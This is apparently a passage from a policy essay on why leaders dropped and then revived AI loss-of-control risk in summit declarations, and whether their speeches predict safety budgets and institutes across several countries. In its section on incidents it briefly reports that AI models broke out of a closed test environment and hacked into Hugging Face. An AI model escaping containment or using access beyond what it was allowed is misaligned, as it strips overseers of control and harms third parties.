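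The size of the group also matters less than how the text is produced. At a summit the host wants every guest to sign, so any guest can bargain over the wording. The Call's organisers released it with the leaders who already agreed, 22 from 20 countries (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026), and left it open to others. A government that disliked the wording could decline to sign but could no longer change it. Bletchley is a serious exception to this argument, because both the United States and China signed a description of "catastrophic" harm there.

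The argument fits New Delhi best. It only partly explains the risk's return, because it shows how a strong text became possible but not why anyone wanted one. Twenty like-minded governments could already have written the Call in 2025.

### What the companies told leaders

Kraus thinks industry lobbying also played a part. His best example is Cédric O, Macron's former minister for digital affairs, who became a co-founder of the AI company Mistral, which raised €105 million in June 2023. O campaigned for lighter European rules and warned that the AI Act "could kill Mistral" if complying with it cost too much. France turned against rules for general-purpose models that year.

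Lobbying of this kind would make leaders wary of regulation, and a leader who doesn't want to regulate has little reason to describe AI as frightening. But the heads of AI companies were themselves describing it that way. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned Congress about extinction. The industry told leaders both that the danger was grave and that the rules should be light, and after 2023 leaders mostly followed the advice on rules.

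AI companies changed their public message in 2026. By 11 June OpenAI had joined Anthropic in asking for an international watchdog, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. Anthropic based its case on internal evidence of recursive self-improvement. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his essay on slowing down nine days before the Call, whose signatories cited such warnings. Two days after the Call, company heads gave the same warning to the Security Council, according to Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026). Mistral signed the Paris declaration in November.

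So the companies' messages fit both dates, but that should arouse some suspicion, because lobbying mostly happens in private and an analyst who credits silence to lobbyists and warnings to chief executives can explain anything a leader says. A stricter claim, that companies will accept leaders naming the danger as long as the remedy stays light, is easier to test. The Paris declaration gives it some support. Developers agreed to support independent testing "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", and CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the text was too weak. Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, even on these light terms.

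### Doubt, then incidents

Perhaps leaders just raise a risk when the evidence makes it look real. In 2024 and 2025 loss of control looked speculative, because experts disagreed about it and nothing dramatic happened until 2026.

The risk's return to leaders' speeches is consistent with a response to recent incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, as Roytburg reports. Anthropic and Google disclosed incidents of their own. The Call appeared about two months later, and its signatories put such events first among their reasons. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, delivered on 23 September, Bengio attributed a "moment of global awakening" to the conduct of AI agents in recent months.

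After the 2025 Paris summit, Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that a major international security incident involving a more powerful model might make governments pay attention to AI risks again. He named this possible cause in advance, whereas people often explain a political change afterward, when they can choose among many causes.

If leaders followed the evidence, they should have become more worried by February 2025, yet the risk disappeared from their speeches. Ó hÉigeartaigh described three months of rapid gains on tests of mathematics, coding and visual reasoning just before the summit. Campos and Touzet wrote of mounting research suggesting that nobody could reliably control how AI systems behave. This evidence changed few speeches because leaders lacked an event to describe. A few break-ins that a prime minister could describe in one sentence had more effect. The need for such an event fits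 both the risk's disappearance and its return.

OpenAI and Anthropic had also asked for a watchdog by June, before OpenAI's July disclosure. The incidents can't have caused that request, though evidence the companies had not yet published may have. Much of the relevant evidence comes from inside the companies, and the public learned of the break-ins because the companies disclosed them, so it is hard to separate the effect of the evidence from that of the chiefs' warnings.

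### Handing the risk to experts

The last explanation is that the risk remains but leaders have handed it to others. A prime minister who has set up an institute, a panel and a ministerial channel to deal with it can reasonably talk about something else.

The most important of these destinations is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley to summarise what scientists know about the risks of advanced AI. An interim version came out for the Seoul summit in May 2024. The first full edition, to which 100 scientists contributed, appeared shortly before the Paris summit, and the second appeared before New Delhi. Both full editions cover loss of control, and both were published during the 28 months when leaders' declarations did not mention it.

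Others kept working on the risk too. Kraus lists joint tests by safety institutes, the Singapore Consensus on research priorities, and a first dialogue on AI between Britain and China. While Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, was talking about opportunity, his then technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic".

Delegation describes Britain well but fits the hosts of the 2025 and 2026 summits much less well. A leader who delegates a job normally shows some interest in the result, but the Paris organisers gave the report only a back room, and the New Delhi declaration does not refer to it. Kraus thinks such work was becoming the exception.

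Delegation to experts explains where leaders got their words when risks returned to their speeches, since the UN's scientific panel and the British safety institute had material ready when leaders wanted it. But experts also had material ready in February 2025, so their work doesn't explain why the risks returned when they did.

### Which explanations fit, and how to separate them

| Explanation | Disappearance by February 2025 | Return in September 2026 | Evidence that would help to decide |
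|---|---|---|---|
| Downs's cycle | Fits | Allows it, but not its timing or size | Yearly polls on AI risk in the countries whose leaders spoke |
| US government | Fits in part; France turned earlier | Does not fit | Drafts of the Paris text from before 20 January 2025 |
| Host's theme | Fits | Does not fit | The Geneva declaration of June 2027 |
| Number of signatories | Fits Paris and New Delhi, not Kananaskis | Fits in part | Whether many more countries join the Call as it stands |
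| Companies' messages | Fits France | Fits | Records of meetings between leaders and company heads |
| Evidence | Fits only if leaders need events | Fits well | What leaders say after a year without incidents |
| Delegation | Fits Britain | Explains the content, not the timing | Whether leaders cite the experts they appointed |

Only the companies' messages and a version of the evidence argument, in which leaders react more to events than to research, come close to explaining both when leaders dropped loss of control and when they took it up again. The US government and the host's theme could explain only when they dropped it. This suggests that the two changes had different causes.

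The drafts from before Trump's inauguration would be the most useful evidence, because they would show directly whether anyone removed a passage on loss of control. If the French draft of December 2024 had no such passage, Washington played little part in the Paris omission. If it had one, the *Times* report becomes much more credible.

The best test of why a risk returns to speeches is a year without serious incidents. If companies report none in 2027 and leaders stop mentioning the risk even though company chiefs keep warning about it, then events were driving the leaders and the warnings were not enough. If leaders keep mentioning it, the chiefs or the new institutions are probably sustaining the subject, a possibility that Downs's critics say he neglected. An incident that companies tried to play down would show whether leaders respond to events even when the industry tells them not to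 worry.

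## Whether the words predict money and institutions

Budgets and institutions may be a better guide than speeches to what a government takes seriously, because a leader can easily drop a risk from a speech, while closing an institute means dismissing staff and cancelling contracts. *Conditional Presidential Priorities*, a study of American presidents' messages to Congress, quotes Joe Biden: "Don't tell me what you value, show me your budget". The study contrasts the State of the Union address, which presidents aim at the public, with the annual budget message, which they aim at policymakers and which contains spending figures. Most leaders' speeches about AI are more like the State of the Union address.

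### What counts as a prediction

Leaders' words predict money only if, after a leader's framing changes, a budget or a mandate (what a body is allowed or required to do) changes to match within a period chosen in advance. The same sequence also has to appear in several countries.

Eighteen months is a reasonable period because a government usually needs about a year to plan a budget and get it through parliament, and a leader who speaks just after one budget has to wait for the next. Money "matches" a speech if it goes to the risk in the speech. If a prime minister starts to warn about losing control of AI, extra money for research on controlling AI is a match, but extra money for catching fraudsters isn't.

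Without that rule, almost any speech would pass. Suppose a government announces some new AI spending every year, and its leader also changes emphasis every year. New money would follow each change in emphasis within 18 months, even if the speeches had no effect on spending.

An event can also prompt both a speech and spending. If hackers use AI to shut down a hospital, the prime minister may give a speech about it and the finance minister may pay for better defences. The speech could come first and still have no effect on the spending.

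### Agenda speeches, laws and budgets

Leaders have talked about AI risk regularly for only about three years, which is too short for a statistical test. Political scientists have run similar tests on other subjects, using the speeches in which governments announce their plans for the year.

*Connecting Government Announcements and Public Policy* (Breunig, Grossman and Schnatterer 2019) compares such speeches with nearly 18,000 laws that eight countries passed between 1983 and 2004. It sorts both into seven broad areas, such as the economy and welfare. It then tests, with 4,718 observations, whether areas that took up more of a country's latest speech also got more laws that quarter.

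The share of a speech given to a policy area predicted how many laws the government passed on it, but only slightly. The estimate for speeches is 0.30 on a logarithmic scale, so a government that spoke about only one area would pass about 35% more laws on it than a government that ignored it. No real speech changes that much. If an area's share of the speech rises by ten percentage points, the estimate implies about 3% more laws, or roughly one extra law every two years in an average area.

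The result is also statistically weak, significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5% level. Without controls for differences between countries and between subjects, the estimate was 6.99, more than twenty times as large. Nearly all of that apparent link arose because some countries pass many more laws than others and some subjects always need more laws. An approaching election made much more difference than a speech, with about 70% more laws in the quarter before the vote.

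Breunig and colleagues left budgets to later research. Their policy areas are also far too broad to isolate AI, which would fall under science and technology and so be grouped with transport and energy under "infrastructure".

There is better evidence on money from studies of American state governors. Kousser and Phillips, in *The Power of American Governors*, followed 1,088 proposals from governors' annual speeches in 28 states. Legislators passed 41% of them and a compromise version of another 18%. In a separate comparison of every state over 20 budget years, each dollar of change that a governor proposed in total spending or revenue led to a change of about 70 cents in the final budget.

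Their explanation is that legislators can ignore a proposed law without consequences, but they have to pass a budget, so they have to bargain with the governor. This suggests that a leader's words predict spending fairly well when they include a sum and the legislature has a deadline, but summit speeches usually involve neither.

Presidents get a smaller share of their proposals enacted than governors, whose rate is 59% if compromise versions count. The Congressional Research Service's *The President's State of the Union Address* (2016) reports that between 1965 and 2015, Congress enacted 39.4% of the proposals in these speeches, fully or in part, during the session in which the president spoke. The rate was 46.1% after an election and 32.1% in second terms.

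The effect of a speech can also fade quickly. Lovett, Bevan and Baumgartner (2014), in *Popular presidents can influence Congress with the State of the Union*, tracked 19 policy areas from 1953 to 2007 and measured how each area's share of congressional hearings changed after the president's address. Congress held more hearings on the subjects that popular presidents stressed, mostly in the three months after the speech, though the effect lasted longer in the House when the president's party controlled it. Unpopular presidents had no effect. A hearing costs much less than an institute, so if attention in Congress often lasts only three months, 18 months is a generous time to allow for funding to follow a speech.

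The research on party priorities and spending is more discouraging. In 1990 Ian Budge and Richard Hofferbert reported that American federal spending closely followed the emphases of party platforms, but Gary King and Michael Laver reanalysed the data and found very small effects. *Searching for Election Effects in US Policymaking and Spending* (Epp, Lovett and Baumgartner, 2012) examined more than 3,600 changes in federal spending between 1947 and 2008, classing each kind of spending by the party associated with it, if any. Of these changes, 24% fitted the president's party, 24% went against it and 52% were neutral. Even when the president's party controlled Congress and could overcome any filibuster in the Senate, only 28% fitted the party, while 21% went against it.

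Epp and colleagues attribute most spending changes to programmes that grow automatically, such as pensions, and to events that any president would have to deal with. AI institutes don't grow automatically, so a leader should find them easier to cut than pensions, but events could easily drive spending on AI. In *Comparing Government Agendas*, Mortensen, Green-Pedersen and colleagues studied annual government speeches in Britain, the Netherlands and Denmark and, according to Breunig and colleagues, found that the duties of governing shape what governments talk about more than their party does. If the same duties shape budgets, speeches and spending will rise and fall together without either causing the other.

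### Britain: the money came first, twice

In April 2023 the British government announced an initial £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. According to Kraus, this taskforce became the safety institute. The original announcement was mostly about helping Britain build and adopt safe AI and develop "sovereign" capabilities, so the stated danger was closer to falling behind than to losing control of AI.

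By late October Rishi Sunak was warning about loss of control, and he announced that the taskforce would become the safety institute. The government had already committed the £100 million, so his words could not have predicted it, but they seem to have changed its purpose.

The next change was in the opposite direction. In January 2025 Keir Starmer presented falling behind as the bigger risk. On 14 February, three days after the Paris summit, his technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute, according to *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), a notice from ADS, the defence and aerospace trade association. Government Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute* lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the risks the institute would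 focus on, and bias was no longer one of its subjects.

A new name and a narrower mandate followed the new wording within about a month. Kyle's department must have begun preparing these changes earlier, so the speech and the new name were probably part of the same plan.

The budget did not change in the same way. Soon after the change of name, the institute launched a £5 million fund for outside researchers, with grants of up to £200,000, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. That is enough for 25 projects at the maximum grant. The AI Security Institute now puts its grant funding at more than £15 million. The Prime Minister's Office also counts £200 million for AI testing and related defences at the last Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years in June 2025, but it doesn't separate the institute's share.

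A coder who recorded only Starmer's main frame would have predicted that the institute's budget would shrink or stay flat, but it grew. The growth was consistent with the rest of what he said, since he never attacked the institute and promised to support it.

The third change came in the Budget of 28 October 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published four days earlier, gives the amounts for the main items. The last column gives the codebook label that best fits each item.

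| Item | Sum | Closest risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120 million, additional | Loss of control and misuse |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | Misuse |
| Disease surveillance and medical countermeasures | £65 million | Misuse, and natural epidemics |
| Centre to find weaknesses in computer systems | £70 million | Misuse |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Misuse |
| Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies | £60 million, additional | Falling behind |
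| Research on how AI will change jobs | £10 million a year | Labour disruption |

The top five items, which are about security, total £415 million. The institute's £120 million is 29% of that, and the institute will spend some of its share on work on misuse. The three ministers whom HM Treasury quotes talk about workers, cyberattacks, biological threats and dependence on foreign technology, but none mentions losing control of AI.

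Andy Burnham warned about self-improving AI on 30 November, 33 days after the Budget. His statement describes the Budget as putting "another £500 million" behind testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The money came before the warning and most of it was for defence against attackers, though someone who read only the statement might think the speech and the money belonged together.

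Events probably explain both. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the package to security incidents during tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which had put pressure on governments. Britain had not signed the Call for Control, the main international warning about the institute's subject, when it appeared in September, but the government increased the institute's budget a few weeks later.

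Over a longer period, the money also influences the words. The letter that gave Burnham his warning came from the institute that grew out of the 2023 taskforce. Without such an institute, a prime minister would have had to rely on what companies and outside academics chose to tell him.

The speech came with a new AI Cabinet Committee, which Burnham will chair. The Prime Minister's Office describes the committee's task as unlocking AI's opportunities while managing the technology safely. A prime minister can set up a committee of ministers without asking parliament for money, which is one reason committees follow speeches so quickly. The committee could matter a great deal if it settles disputes between departments over AI rules, or very little if it rarely meets.

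### The United States: a new name and a task force

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American safety institute in London in November 2023. In its March 2024 spending law, Congress allowed up to $10 million for it, while Britain had started its own institute with the equivalent of about $125 million.

The change in wording coincided with a change of president. On his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Three weeks later in Paris, JD Vance presented regulation as the danger. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Kraus reports that its new duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign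 governments".

The new duty closely matches Vance's complaint, four months earlier, that foreign governments were "tightening the screws" on American companies. But the same officials kept the testing, so official language changed much more than the centre's work did. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 put the centre in charge of evaluating frontier models for risks to national security, a job its predecessor had already begun.

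The centre's funding is harder to follow because the centre is part of NIST, the standards agency, and Congress pays for NIST's research mostly through one large account. If staff moved between the centre and other NIST projects, a cut or an increase might not show up in the budget.

In autumn 2026 the institution came, unusually, before the softer language. On 4 October, twelve days after rejecting international control of AI at the UN, Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, the Washington Examiner reported. He first said in November that he didn't mind guardrails.

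Based on Trump's words in September, one would have expected him to create no new body. The choice of an intelligence chief suggests that he was more concerned with foreign rivals and attackers than with runaway AI. That would fit his speeches better, but it is a guess from one appointment. As in Britain, the leader could act without waiting for a vote on money.

### France and the EU: large sums, mostly other people's

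At the Paris summit, President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI. The money was private and foreign, and the French state contributed mainly sites, electricity connections and faster permits. The United Arab Emirates made the largest promise, €30 billion to €50 billion for a data centre campus, and the Canadian fund manager Brookfield promised €20 billion. The sum fits Macron's warning that France was too slow, but it reflects investors' hopes of profit as much as the government's fears.

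On 31 January 2025, France created its own safety institute, INESIA, to evaluate AI's dangers. Ten days later, it opened a summit whose declaration contained almost nothing about those dangers. The government did not set up a new legal body for INESIA, which coordinates four existing organisations, including the national cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria.

Ursula von der Leyen announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion, on the summit's second day. Companies and investors pledged about €150 billion of this, and €50 billion was to be public money. The total included €20 billion for AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training models. The European Commission said its first contribution would come from existing programmes, including Horizon Europe, the EU's research fund.

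Kraus notes that the Commission also withdrew its proposed AI liability directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. It did so on the day von der Leyen promised to cut red tape, so the promise and the withdrawal again look like one decision.

The AI Act itself was harder to change. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, on the schedule set a year earlier. Leaders need votes to abandon a law, so a change in their tone affects laws less than it affects proposals.

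### India and Canada: computing against safety

India's case is the easiest to measure because the government published a breakdown when the cabinet approved its IndiaAI Mission in March 2024. The mission has a budget of 10,372 crore rupees over five years, about $1.25 billion. (A crore is ten million.)

| Part of the mission | Crore rupees | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 4,563 | 44.0% |
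| Innovation centre | 1,971 | 19.0% |
| Finance for start-ups | 1,943 | 18.7% |
| Skills | 883 | 8.5% |
| Applications | 689 | 6.6% |
| Datasets | 200 | 1.9% |
| Safe and trusted AI | 20 | 0.2% |
| Running costs | 103 | 1.0% |

India planned to spend over 220 times as much on computing power as on safety. In January 2025 it added a safety institute, which it ran under the smallest budget line in the table. Thirteen months later, Narendra Modi spoke at length about access to AI at a summit whose declaration did not contain the word "safety".

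His words closely matched the funding, which came almost two years earlier. The budget may therefore have shaped the speech, since hosts tend to advertise what their government has already paid for. The institute fits this explanation less well. India set it up before the summit, and its officials later listed loss of control among AI's risks, but the declaration mentioned neither development.

Canada's figures follow a similar pattern. In April 2024 the government announced C$2.4 billion for AI, including C$2 billion for computing power, C$50 million for a safety institute and C$50 million for retraining workers whose jobs AI might disrupt. Computing power therefore received 40 times as much as the safety institute. Canada later hosted the G7 summit whose AI statement did not contain the word "safety". The institute continued to operate, and Kraus mentions a recent memorandum of understanding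 between it and its British counterpart.

Testing is cheap compared with computing power, so these ratios exaggerate the difference in concern. A country could fund an excellent safety institute with 2% of its AI budget but would struggle to do so with 0.2%, particularly when the total is as small as India's.

### The network loses a word as well

The safety institutes work together in an international network, which the United States launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with nine other members, including Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU. At the launch, governments and foundations announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as deepfakes.

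In December 2025 the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" and "institutes". The change made sense once the American and British bodies no longer called themselves safety institutes. The new name describes the work more accurately, since the members spend much of their time comparing methods for testing models, but it leaves out what they are testing for.

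The clearest sequence in the record began in early 2025, when leaders stopped talking about safety. The two most prominent institutes dropped the word from their names by June, and the network followed in December. A count of institutions with "safety" in their names would show a collapse that does not appear in the number of countries testing frontier models.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Leaders' words | Money | Name or mandate | Order |
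|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2023 | Sunak frames loss of control, October | £100 million, April | Taskforce becomes the AI Safety Institute, November | Money, words, institute |
| Britain, 2025 | Starmer frames falling behind, January | £200 million at the Spending Review, June | "Safety" becomes "Security", February | Words, name, money |
| Britain, 2026 | Burnham frames loss of control, 30 November | £500 million in the Budget, 28 October | AI Cabinet Committee, 30 November | Money, then words and committee |
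| United States, 2025 | Vance frames falling behind, February | Hard to separate from NIST's budget | Safety institute becomes a centre for "Standards and Innovation", June | Words, name |
| United States, 2026 | Trump denies the danger, September; accepts some guardrails, November | Not clear | "Super Intelligence Force", October | Denial, task force, softer words |
| France, 2025 | Macron frames falling behind, February | €109 billion, private and foreign | Safety institute, January | Institute, then words and pledge |
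| EU, 2025 | Von der Leyen stresses competition, February | €200 billion, a quarter of it public | Liability proposal withdrawn, February | All together |
| India, 2024–2026 | Modi stresses access, February 2026 | 44% for computing power, 0.2% for safety, March 2024 | Safety institute, January 2025 | Money, institute, words |

Britain and the United States in 2025 are the only cases in which leaders' words changed first and a matching change to an institution's name or mandate followed within 18 months. No case clearly shows the same sequence for public money. The EU comes nearest, but von der Leyen announced the sum in the speech itself, and part of the public share came from existing budgets. In Britain in 2025, money followed the words but went to a purpose that Starmer had played down.

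Eight cases from five governments are a small sample, and they aren't independent, since Starmer, Vance, Macron and von der Leyen all spoke within a month of one another. The sample includes only leaders who talked about AI. A fair test would also check whether budgets changed in countries whose leaders said nothing about it.

### Old pledges in new announcements

Governments sometimes announce the same sum more than once, which can make money appear to follow a speech. In January 2026 the British government promised a Sovereign AI Unit with "up to £500 million" to invest in British companies. *Reeves tells AI entrepreneurs to come to UK amid new institute* (Learmouth, 2026) reports that Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, announced a £500 million commitment for AI start-ups before the unit launched in April. This was probably the same money, though the article doesn't mention the unit in that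 passage. TechRound (2026) reports the same sum again at the launch. Adding up the three announcements would give a total of £1.5 billion.

The "£500 million" in Burnham's statement is a separate sum, for security. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, puts the Budget's total at more than £700 million, which covers British technology firms as well as AI safety. The £500 million and the earlier £200 million in Burnham's statement also add up to £700 million, but the match with the Budget's total is a coincidence.

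A few words help separate new money from old. "Additional" suggests new money, and HM Treasury uses it for both the AI Security Institute and the Sovereign AI Fund. "Up to" gives a ceiling, and "mobilise" usually means the government hopes others will provide the money. The best check is whether the department's total budget rises, since a minister can fund an "additional" item by cutting another one.

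The new AI Biosecurity Lab will get £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in credits to use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Companies value credits at the price they would charge a customer, which is more than it costs them to run the models. The credits could still be useful to scientists, but they should not count as public spending on biosecurity, and they leave the lab dependent on companies whose products the AI Security Institute tests.

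### Why money continues after the words change

The British institute survived Starmer's change of emphasis, and the American one survived Vance's, for several ordinary reasons. Governments set some budgets for years at a time, as Britain does at a Spending Review, so a speech in the middle of the period comes too late to change them. Staff have contracts, and companies have agreed to give the institutes access to models before release. Closing an institute also makes a government look as if it doesn't care about safety, while renaming it lets ministers claim a fresh start.

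Renaming an institute can also protect its work from politicians who distrust the phrase "AI safety", but subjects that don't fit the new name can be dropped. Britain's institute kept its funding but stopped working on bias, a change its budget alone would not show.

Burnham's speech allows a cleaner test because its date and subject are both clear. Eighteen months from 30 November 2026 is May 2028, after the Budget due in autumn 2027. If his words predict funding, the AI Security Institute should by then have a further increase for work on controlling AI, on top of the £120 million it already had when he spoke. A larger cyber defence budget or a new announcement of the same £120 million wouldn't count.
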